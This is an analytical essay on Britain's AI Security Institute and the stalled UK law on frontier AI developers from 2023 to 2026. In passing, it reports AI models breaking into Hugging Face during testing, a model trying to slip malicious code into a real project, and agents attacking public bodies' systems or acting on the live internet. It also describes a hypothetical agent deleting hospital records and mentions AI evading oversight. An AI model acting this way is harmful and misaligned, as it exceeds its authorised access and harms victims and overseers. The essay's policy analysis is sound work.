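A developer that cooperates with AISI gets free testing and national security advice. It can also mention the testing in its safety documents, which may reassure a bank or hospital that cannot examine a frontier model itself. One company's disaster can damage its competitors, as the chemical industry learned from Bhopal, so even a careful developer benefits if AISI catches another's mistake.

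These benefits raise the amount a developer will spend on cooperating. If cooperation is worth £8 million to it in its own right, it will spend up to £8 million with no threat of a law, £13 million when a law that would cost it £50 million has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and £38 million when the chance is 60 per cent.

Private benefits can therefore explain why a developer gives AISI access to a model for a few weeks, but they are a much weaker reason to postpone a profitable launch. Developers may also make the most effort where outsiders can see it. King and Lenox warned that membership of a voluntary scheme can act as a "smoke screen" that makes poor performers look like good ones. An announcement that AISI has tested a model could have the same effect if nobody learns what AISI found.

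The benefits firms get from cooperating also do not guarantee AISI access to their models if a more powerful government objects, as the reported American intervention of September 2026 showed. For a few weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic could have lost the White House's goodwill by sharing models with AISI, and that goodwill was probably worth far more to them than free testing.

### Developers that ask for a law

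Two leading developers have gone further and called for binding rules, at least in the United States. OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September 2026. In it, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), said that AI's growing role in its own development required "more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover only the few laboratories with the most capable systems, and would include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents.

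OpenAI wants American states to keep legislating until Congress acts. Lehane endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, protections for young users of companion chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He also invited other developers to agree on voluntary standards immediately. He called for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop, but did not ask for a British law.

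According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic had already proposed stronger powers in June, under a testing regime modelled on aviation in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI's proposal that month also made government testing compulsory, but the testers could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline.

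OpenAI lobbied against California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, then asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026. It may have sincerely changed its mind in light of new evidence, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company then paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had better security, and said that its new safeguards had brought great cost and delay. Lehane acknowledged that the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some bills it had previously declined to endorse.

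A company in this position has good reason to want a law that binds its rivals too. Suppose a precaution costs it £30 million, of which £20 million is business lost to competitors that don't take the same precaution. A law requiring them all to take it would cut the company's cost to £10 million. Without that law, the company might sincerely want to be more careful but be unwilling to act alone.

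Sceptics think OpenAI is trying to keep competitors out. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August proposals could create a "moat" around established developers, because newer ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI had used a similar argument against state rules a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out that well-funded laboratories already do everything on Lehane's list. It adds that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally backs a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules.

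Lehane answers the charge by saying that the rules should not apply to start-ups or other small developers. This helps, but Khan notes that a start-up would still face the full cost as soon as it reached the frontier. She also warns that OpenAI's June plan could leave a gap, because Congress might override state laws before the federal tests meant to replace them existed.

Kimura thought both explanations could be true, and a proposal's content is easier to judge than its motive. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it asked for a duty to tell victims when its models break into their systems, which would have applied to its own most embarrassing incident of the year. However, the June plan included no power to stop a release, which is a weakness. Anthropic's proposal is better on this point, although a company risks little by supporting a strict rule until a legislature is close to passing it.

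British ministers can't easily threaten a developer with a law it wants, but its support should make legislation politically easier. It is uncertain how much easier, because OpenAI made its requests to Washington and California. A company can welcome a single American law and still oppose a separate British one that adds to its costs.

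## How a testing institute changes a government's own will to legislate

Even if developers ask for a law, a Bill has little chance in Parliament unless the government wants it. AISI affects ministers' willingness to legislate in two opposite ways. Its experts can warn ministers of dangers, and those warnings can help people who want stricter rules. But ministers can also present the institute as proof that they have acted, and they may fear that it would lose the cooperation it needs if they passed a law. Both effects appeared within a week. On 30 November 2026 the government published a stark warning from AISI, and on 6 December the Business Secretary rejected calls to make independent testing compulsory.

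### A warning from inside government

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also told Burnham that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable evidence the techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

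*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two measures of the trend. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures came from the companies. AISI can test a finished model itself, but it learns how a developer is building the next one largely from what the developer chooses to disclose.

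A minister who hears such a warning from a company or a campaign group may wonder what it stands to gain. AISI has no product to sell, and its staff have examined models that most outside experts have not. Burnham took the letter seriously enough to ask AISI to publish it. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his announcements, including a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair and a plan to seek an international agreement through the G20 group of large economies. He asked companies to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but none of these measures placed a legal duty on frontier developers.

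It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the letter. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, so he was already concerned. A cyberattack, probably carried out with AI tools, had also just forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that AI had grown in importance as an issue at an "unbelievable" speed since July. AISI's published findings may have contributed to that, but so did hacks and outages that the public would have noticed without AISI.

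The letter also fits only partly with the government's 2024 conditions for legislating. It comes close to showing that existing safeguards are no longer adequate, at least for the systems developers expect to build next. But ministers also had to identify measures that would reduce the risk in a targeted way, and de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there were "no known methods" for making a model do what its developers intend every time. A minister who favours a law can treat this as a reason to restrict development until such methods exist, while one who opposes it can reply that Parliament cannot require companies to use a technique nobody has invented. That reply is much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which a company can meet without knowing how to prevent them.

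### Groups with something to gain from stricter rules

A warning can lose its influence once news coverage fades. An organised group that benefits from regulation lasts longer, and research on climate policy suggests that governments can create such groups on purpose.

Economists have long regarded a carbon price as the cheapest way to cut emissions, but voters and heavy industry often resist it. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) observed that the European Union and California began by supporting clean energy, which was more popular. This support created wind and solar companies, and workers and investors came to depend on them. It also lowered the cost of the technology. By the time governments proposed a carbon price, they had allies who would profit from it, and businesses had cheaper ways to comply.

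*Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (Pahle et al., 2018) develops this into a more general framework, using Germany and California as cases. It examines how an early policy could lower the barriers that stop governments from adopting stricter rules. These barriers concern cost, the distribution of gains and losses among interest groups, the capability of public institutions, and the fear that other countries will benefit without contributing. AISI has some effect on all four.

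| Barrier | How early climate policy can lower it | Nearest equivalent in British AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Wider use makes clean energy cheaper | AISI publishes free testing software, which would make compulsory tests cheaper |
| Interest groups | Clean energy firms gain from further rules | Private testing firms would gain from compulsory tests |
| Public institutions | Officials learn to measure emissions and run programmes | AISI has expert staff and working tests |
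| Free-riding | Other countries adopt similar policies | Ten other countries have set up similar institutes |

AISI's main effect has probably been to make public institutions more capable. It has done much less to create interest groups, which are central to Meckling and colleagues' explanation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, services that test and vouch for AI systems. Such an industry would have good reason to lobby for compulsory testing. But AI testing companies employ specialists in a few cities, whereas German wind and solar power gave an income to farmers, householders and installers across the country. AISI's staff understand the case for a law better than almost anyone, but as civil servants they cannot campaign for one. AISI also tests models for free, which may even take work from the private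 testers who could campaign.

The early climate policies were also laws. Germany required utilities to buy renewable electricity from 1991, more than a decade before the European carbon market opened. California set its utilities a legal target for renewable power in 2002, about ten years before its own carbon market. In both places legislators moved from one binding rule to a stricter one. British ministers would be introducing their first binding rule on frontier models, and climate sequencing offers little evidence about how a government does that.

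Technical progress helped climate regulators by making it cheaper for companies to comply. In AI it can make a regulator's job harder, because AISI has to keep replacing its tests as new models become too capable for them.

Meckling and colleagues also warned that early beneficiaries can capture too much of the money and lock a government into its first policy. In Britain, the developers and AISI itself benefit from the voluntary arrangement and could likewise lock the government into it.

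### Does visible action reduce the demand for a law?

Substitution can happen without anyone planning it. People may feel that somebody is dealing with the problem, and two sets of experiments suggest that even a modest measure can have this effect.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, examined voluntary programmes in which companies limit their harm to the environment. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, whose demands can lead to regulation, fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules from government. The effect was greatest when every company in an industry had joined.

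In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) studied a measure that a government might introduce itself, a nudge that automatically enrolled households in green electricity and let them opt out. A country can adopt both this nudge and a carbon tax. Yet in six experiments, one of them on people involved in policymaking, introducing the nudge reduced support for the tax. The researchers attributed this to false hope, since the nudge seemed to offer progress at almost no cost. The effect disappeared when they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax, and the nudge remained as popular as before.

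Like the measures in these experiments, AISI is cheap and popular and does not restrict anyone, but neither study tested a public body whose job is to look for danger. An official tester might reassure people more than a company's promise, because it is independent. It might also reassure them less, because it publishes findings such as those in the November letter, whereas a green electricity default does not keep producing evidence that it is inadequate. Participants in such experiments also react to a short description, while British ministers and MPs have had three years to see what AISI can and cannot do. Even a large change in opinion may not affect what a government puts in its legislative programme.

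The experiments are more useful for judging when AISI is likely to take the place of a law. If full participation reassures people most, Britain's incomplete arrangement should reassure them less, since Meta and xAI were not among the three companies Narayan listed in July. But people will only be less reassured if they know which companies are missing, and the government usually refuses to tell them. The carbon tax experiments suggest that ministers who praise AISI should also explain that it cannot stop a model's release.

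British ministers have seldom cited AISI directly as a reason to avoid a law. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute*, a written answer from the technology department, that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This did not settle who should oversee frontier models, which the government had already accepted do not fit within any one regulator's remit. In September 2026, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne's committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", a position no AISI finding could contradict.

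Spending on AISI may do more than argument to relieve the pressure for a law, because a government can announce money much faster than it can pass a controversial Bill. The November Budget put another £500 million into a package that included frontier AI testing and cyber defences.

Using AISI as a substitute for legislation has not ended the demand for it, however. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" for the entire AI supply chain. MPs on Byrne's committee cited AISI's limits as grounds for legislation, writing in November that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe. *The UK's AI Security Institute*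 (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading a "delicate path" while such calls grew louder. Many of the people who know AISI's work best have concluded that it is not enough, although the calls for legislation might have been louder without it.

### The fear of losing access

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, gave a different reason for not legislating on the BBC on 6 December. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He said the challenge would be if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He saw the race as largely between the United States and China, and thought proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

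Reynolds argued that a British law would not work, because the most advanced developers are abroad and would carry on regardless of what Parliament did. He also argued that it would be harmful, because those developers might keep their models out of Britain. In his remark about players and rules, he conceded that having no rules is bad.

The first claim is a persuasive argument against a law meant to slow AI development worldwide. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Press Association). But a law can be worthwhile without making the risks go away. A law requiring developers to report serious incidents involving British users could help hospitals and banks protect themselves, even if it did not delay any models in California.

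The second claim is about customers' access to models, which is different from AISI's access to them before release. British companies mostly buy advanced AI as a subscription or through a cloud service, so Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) points out that rules on releasing products in Britain could affect many industries at once. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is legally correct, and a developer that wants British revenue has a reason to accept reasonable terms, but some developers might still refuse them or launch later in Britain than elsewhere. The risk depends on how much a law requires, since a developer is far more likely to postpone a launch over a six-month test than over a form it must complete after an accident.

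The events of 2026 support Reynolds's premise that Britain's access is fragile, but they weaken his conclusion, because they show that declining to legislate does not secure access. American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models for a time in June, though Britain had no AI law that could have provoked this. The following month, researchers at the Oxford Martin School, a research centre at Oxford University, told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the best models. The school's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) adds that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent. In September, the White House reportedly asked developers to hold models back from AISI.

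Only the extra risk that a law creates counts against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to the newest models is worth £1 billion a year to Britain, and that a testing law would raise the chance of losing it in any year from 20 to 30 per cent. The law would then add an expected cost of £100 million a year. Counting the whole 30 per cent would give £300 million, three times too much. If the law also prevented £150 million of harm a year and cost £30 million to administer and obey, it would be worth passing, but the £300 million figure would make it seem not to be.

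Officials also worry that a new regulator could lead American developers to stop giving AISI early access to their models, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. This is plausible even if the regulator is a separate body, because a developer might expect whatever it shows AISI to reach the regulator. Parliament could forbid AISI to pass on what it learns, but the regulator would then have to make decisions without the country's best evidence. A right to demand models would make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill, but only for models covered by British law.

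Senior figures within the British state have emphasised different things. The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for independent evaluation before release to become an established requirement, as in aviation and medicine. She contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent worldwide on AI. She did not necessarily want the British statute that Reynolds opposed, since a requirement could rest on an international agreement or on industry practice. The government plans to seek agreement abroad first while keeping the option of acting sooner at home.

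The Oxford researchers proposed that Britain depend less on the United States by controlling the computing power it needs for critical national functions and developing advanced models with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. If this succeeded, Britain would have less to lose from a dispute with an American developer. But a consortium that started now would probably take years to catch up.

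Reynolds's argument also changes how AISI's success affects the prospects for legislation. Sunak's reason for waiting was that Britain did not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it, so every useful test brought a law slightly closer. If the government is instead waiting because it fears losing access, better work by AISI can make a law less likely, because the government then has more to lose. In July, Narayan described the improvement in access as a success of the voluntary approach. By Reynolds's reasoning, that improvement is also a reason to keep the approach.

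### People who move between government and developers

An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may come to share their views. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. AISI is not a regulator, but the same pressures can affect its advice. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture in AI policy, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It recommended safeguards in the technology department and regulators against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", as IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reported. Capture can happen without anyone behaving improperly, because people who share training, friends and career prospects may also share assumptions.

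Two of the main architects of the British approach now have ties to Anthropic. Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to the company in 2025. Former ministers had to seek advice on such jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), whose letter to him, *Business appointment application* (2025), is the fullest official account of the case. It lists one meeting with Anthropic while he was Prime Minister, a round table in May 2023 that included other companies. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. He told ACOBA that the company contacted him after he stepped down as Leader of the Opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he did in office.

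ACOBA did see other risks, because Sunak had introduced policies that could be seen as benefiting a company such as Anthropic, and the appointment might appear to give it unfair access and influence during intense debate about AI regulation. ACOBA therefore barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, initiating contact with the government on the company's behalf, or advising on bids or contracts related to the government's work. These limits ended in July 2026, two years after he left office and about two months before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and MPs are separately banned from paid lobbying.

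ACOBA's letter is good evidence against a corrupt bargain between Sunak and Anthropic. It is weaker evidence on whether the prospect of jobs at AI companies makes ministers more sympathetic to the industry, because a decision not to legislate benefits every frontier developer and so would not appear in a search for decisions specific to one of them. But almost two years before he took the Anthropic job, Sunak explained publicly why he was against rushing to regulate, and his presumption in favour of innovation is common among politicians who never work for an AI company.

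The evidence about Clifford is thinner. In her September letter about his roles at Anthropic and ARIA, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before letting him keep both posts, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between them. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing him from particular decisions. These are a parliamentary committee chair's questions, not findings against him, and the letter contains no evidence that he passed on information or influenced AISI, which is separate from ARIA. It does show that he went on to represent a company that benefits from the voluntary testing he had defended.

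Irving and Leung moved the other way, from leading developers to AISI. Without such recruits, AISI would understand its subject less well, and a ban on hiring them would probably do more harm than good. To find out whether their backgrounds affect AISI's judgement, a researcher would need to know where its staff go when they leave, and whether it treats likely future employers more gently than other companies. Some of its published work is hard to reconcile with capture. AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and told the Prime Minister that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. But a body can be frank about a model's dangers and still hesitate to recommend a law that would upset the model's developer.

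### Answering to Parliament

MPs are well placed to notice if AISI becomes too close to developers, but in 2026 they had trouble getting a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had left his committee's July request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. He wrote that the evidence was central to the committee's inquiry and that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way.

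His letter shows that AISI was slow to answer, but doesn't explain why. AISI may have wanted to avoid difficult questions, particularly after its own agents acted on the live internet in late July. The delay may also have been due to ordinary confusion, as Burnham had just become Prime Minister and abolished AISI's department. The dispute did not last long, and AISI appeared before the committee with senior officials on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had described the safety concerns that led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

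AISI's legal position makes this kind of difficulty more likely. No Act requires it to report to Parliament each year or to say which companies refused it access to a model. Its staff are civil servants, who give evidence to committees on behalf of ministers. An MP who asks whether AISI needs legal powers will therefore normally hear the government's policy, even if the experts privately disagree with it. The November letter became public because the Prime Minister asked AISI to publish it, and a future Prime Minister could keep a similar warning private.

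## What happened to the promised British law, 2023 to 2026

In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology predicted that every country would eventually legislate on AI, but its conditions for legislating left the timing to ministers. Labour, then in opposition, went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" without making this depend on voluntary measures failing first. By December 2026 Labour had governed for almost two and a half years under two Prime Ministers without introducing a Bill on those companies. The closest it had come was a clause on AI incidents in a cyber security Bill.

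### The promise recedes

Labour's promise became vaguer as soon as the party took office. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, Keir Starmer's government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but its list of Bills for the session included no AI Bill. The list did include a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers used two years later for their AI clause.

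In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that the voluntary testing agreements were working, and that a Bill in the coming year would make them legally binding and move AISI to arm's length from ministers. This plan to convert a voluntary arrangement into binding law broke with the conditions of February 2024, under which a voluntary scheme that worked was a reason not to legislate.

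The government postponed the Bill twice in 2025. In February the *Guardian* reported, citing three Labour sources, that the Bill would not appear before the summer because ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration. They had hoped to publish it before Christmas. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" Bill that covered copyright as well as safety, and that it would not be ready for the next King's Speech. The short Bill he had put aside would have required companies to hand their models to AISI for testing.

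Adding copyright made the Bill much harder to pass. The government had spent that spring fighting the House of Lords over AI companies' use of creative work, and musicians and technology firms were still far from a compromise. The Bill's safety tests were unrelated to that dispute, but Kyle's new plan delayed them until it ended.

Kyle left the post in September 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* noted that the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, carried the cyber Bill over into the new session. No Bill on frontier developers followed.

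### A plan without a department

According to a *Guardian* report of 18 September 2026, Starmer's ministers explored a law on testing models before release, but the plan lapsed. If the report is right, they had returned to the central idea of Kyle's first Bill.

The department working on the plan did not last either. In his first week as Prime Minister, Burnham spread responsibility for technology across several departments. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) said the change had divided experts. His stated priorities were the cost of living, devolution and social care, and he also scrapped the government's digital identity scheme.

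Burnham's ministers may have considered the testing law and rejected it, or it may have lapsed because nobody took it up. The cyber Bill, which survived the same upheaval, was already in the House of Lords, with a published text and a minister to take it through. A policy that exists only in officials' drafts can lapse without anyone having to explain why.

### The AI minister's case against a Bill for its own sake

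At the Labour conference in late September, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to Breese, he argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

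John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains a model on their work without a licence, but that is different from a ban on training. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. A larger weakness in Narayan's argument is that a rule discouraging training in Britain does little to protect British hospitals and banks, which use frontier models trained abroad.

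By then the pressure for a law was growing. Breese attributes this partly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly, and partly to reports that American companies' agents had attacked the computer systems of public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Narayan responded by calling on countries to strengthen their defences. Stronger defences make sense against open models and foreign attackers, which British law may be unable to reach, but they do not help the government find out what has gone wrong inside a developer.

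Narayan (2026) set out his position more fully at Imperial College London on 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that in 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. He concluded that protecting people takes more than new laws and requires "institutions with deep expertise".

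The history supports only part of this conclusion. The inspectors made factory law more effective, but an Act of Parliament created their posts and gave them the right to enter mills and make enforceable rules. AISI has expertise but no legal right to test models. The institute that Kyle's first Bill would have produced, which would have had that right, would be a closer modern equivalent of the 1833 inspectorate.

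Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, he told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks. The package did not make this a legal duty. The government said it would explore changes to the cyber Bill to protect essential services against loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight, and would consider how organisations could report near misses. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, described the legislative part as "tweaks". Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, asked whether the pledges went far enough.

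The Cabinet Office also confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the American government. This suggests AISI had regained at least some of the access it reportedly lost in September, though the announcement did not specify which models AISI had or whether it received them before release.

### How AI came into the cyber Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules requiring operators of essential services to protect their networks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it toughens the duties on services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and increases the fines. Organisations will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties apply to those who run services, so an AI developer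 is not covered merely because it makes a powerful model.

Members of both Houses tried to bring AI into the Bill well before the government did. On 5 February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed an addition to the clause on incident reports (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would have required a hospital or power company to state whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine learning system, even if staff had prevented the damage. Eight months later the government said it would look at a very similar idea.

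Written evidence to the Bill's Commons committee cited AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in calling for better information about incidents. It also identified two weaknesses in the Bill. Regulators could designate a company as a critical supplier, but this would not place any baseline duties on the company, and the Bill left out the public sector.

In March an MP asked Narayan whether the reporting criteria would capture new kinds of AI failure in critical infrastructure. He replied that the Bill made "vital updates" to the existing regulations.

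In June, Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, proposed a far stronger measure. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have given ministers "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system threatened a catastrophe, according to Computer Weekly. Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, supported the amendment. Ministers would not have needed a developer's agreement, but they could have acted only against equipment within reach of British law, and most frontier models run largely on computers elsewhere.

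MPs debated new clauses for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 16 June, including one for a review of foreign state ownership of regulated companies (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The bill had reached the Lords by the next day, according to the list of versions in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. On 14 July, parliamentarians complained that it still had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026).

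The government then showed it was willing to add large powers late in a Bill's passage. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments published on 24 August that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to restrict, disable or remove its products. The minister would not have to send the supplier a copy of the order. Ministers adapted these powers from the ones they had used against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

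An AI developer could presumably be such a supplier. A minister who thought its model endangered national security could then order a power company to stop using it. But the order would bind only the power company, so the developer would not have to test the model, fix it or show it to AISI.

### What the October amendment does

The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* explains that the amendment would help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Industry consultation and secondary legislation would follow. The clause is therefore an enabling power, and any new reporting duties would depend on the regulations ministers make under it.

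Five days later, Smith (2026) gave the clause a much broader reading in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and punish those that refused. On this reading, a developer would fall under the Bill as a critical supplier. If an energy company or data centre used its model, or a product built on an open-weight model, the developer could face regulation even if it had no office in Britain.

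The two accounts are compatible if one describes what ministers intend and the other describes what the clause's wording would allow. An enabling power often permits more than the government of the day intends, and a later government can use the rest. But two pieces of evidence count against reading the clause as a general power over developers that ministers are ready to use. In November, a month after the government tabled the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed compulsory access to models, incident reporting and a power to stop a system as gaps. In December, Reynolds opposed compulsory testing.

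Examples help show whom the clause might cover. Suppose an AI agent that manages bookings at a hospital wipes the hospital's patient records. The hospital provides an essential service, so new regulations could readily require it to explain the agent's part in the failure. If staff stop the agent before it deletes anything, a duty to report serious attacks would probably not apply, and ministers would need a rule on near misses.

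The break-in at Hugging Face in July would be much harder for British rules to cover. It began during a developer's own tests in the United States, and the victim was another technology company. On Smith's reading, the rules might apply if an essential service in Britain depended on the developer, but on the narrower reading they would not. Given the weakness described in the written evidence, even a developer that a regulator had designated a critical supplier might have few duties until ministers wrote some.

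Smith also objected to how late the clause arrived. She expected the debates on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. Limited scrutiny matters more for an enabling power than for an ordinary clause, because MPs and peers can usually only accept or reject the regulations that follow, not amend them. The power would let a government regulate frontier developers quickly, but opponents could fairly say that Parliament had never debated the actual rules.

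Her other worry was that regulation would delay British access to new models. She cited research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain had no law on frontier models, so its 7 per cent must have other causes. Even if AI law caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, that would be four releases in every hundred.

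Parliament had not passed the Bill by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass it and would table one more amendment. By then the Bill had completed its main stages in the Commons and, if Smith was right about the October debates, the last stage for substantial changes in the Lords. MPs must also agree to any change made in the Lords.

### The guardrails and the Manchester Compact

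Burnham's announcements of 30 November went well beyond cyber security. He called for international agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

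He wants the G20 to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami.

The first guardrail has to wait for methods that, as AISI told Burnham, nobody has yet. Parliament could enact the second and third without those methods or another country's permission, by requiring companies that sell AI in Britain to report incidents there and admit independent assessors. Burnham has adopted these as international aims, but his government declines to make independent testing compulsory in Britain.

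A reasonable argument for this order is that a requirement the United States accepted would cover the main developers where they work, and no company could avoid it by launching late in Britain. But Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, points out that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members, so even a successful compact would need national laws or company promises to take effect. Critics in TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* say that momentum from the Bletchley summit faded in this way, as calls for binding international action gave way to voluntary approaches.

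The government's position in December was therefore to regulate how essential services handle AI-related cyber incidents and to seek international agreement on how developers behave. On 6 December, Reynolds added that a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive, according to the *Financial Times*, which Constantin cites. Narayan's promise to legislate "wherever necessary" technically remained open, but his colleague Reynolds had ruled out the measure Kyle had planned in 2024.

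### Why the law did not come

The explanation for the missing law changed at almost every stage.

| When | What happened to the law | Reason given or apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Bill slips to the summer at the earliest | Ministers want to stay in step with Washington, according to Labour sources |
| June 2025 | The Bill slips past the next King's Speech | A wider Bill should also cover copyright |
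| Summer 2026 | The plan for a testing law lapses | A new Prime Minister abolishes the department |
| September 2026 | Narayan declines to introduce a Bill for its own sake | Nobody can legally build a frontier model in Britain |
| December 2026 | Reynolds rejects compulsory testing | Britain could lose access to models |

Sunak's original reason, that Britain did not yet understand AI well enough, does not appear in the table. It still has some force for AI agents. Osborne Clarke summarises guidance from the cyber security agencies of Britain and four allies, which warns that it can be difficult to identify and explain when and how an agent has gone wrong. Regulations on incidents would have to deal with this. But Labour's promise became weaker as AISI published more, which suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle. AISI also gives the government more than 100 technical experts to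 consult, which makes it harder to justify delay by a lack of understanding.

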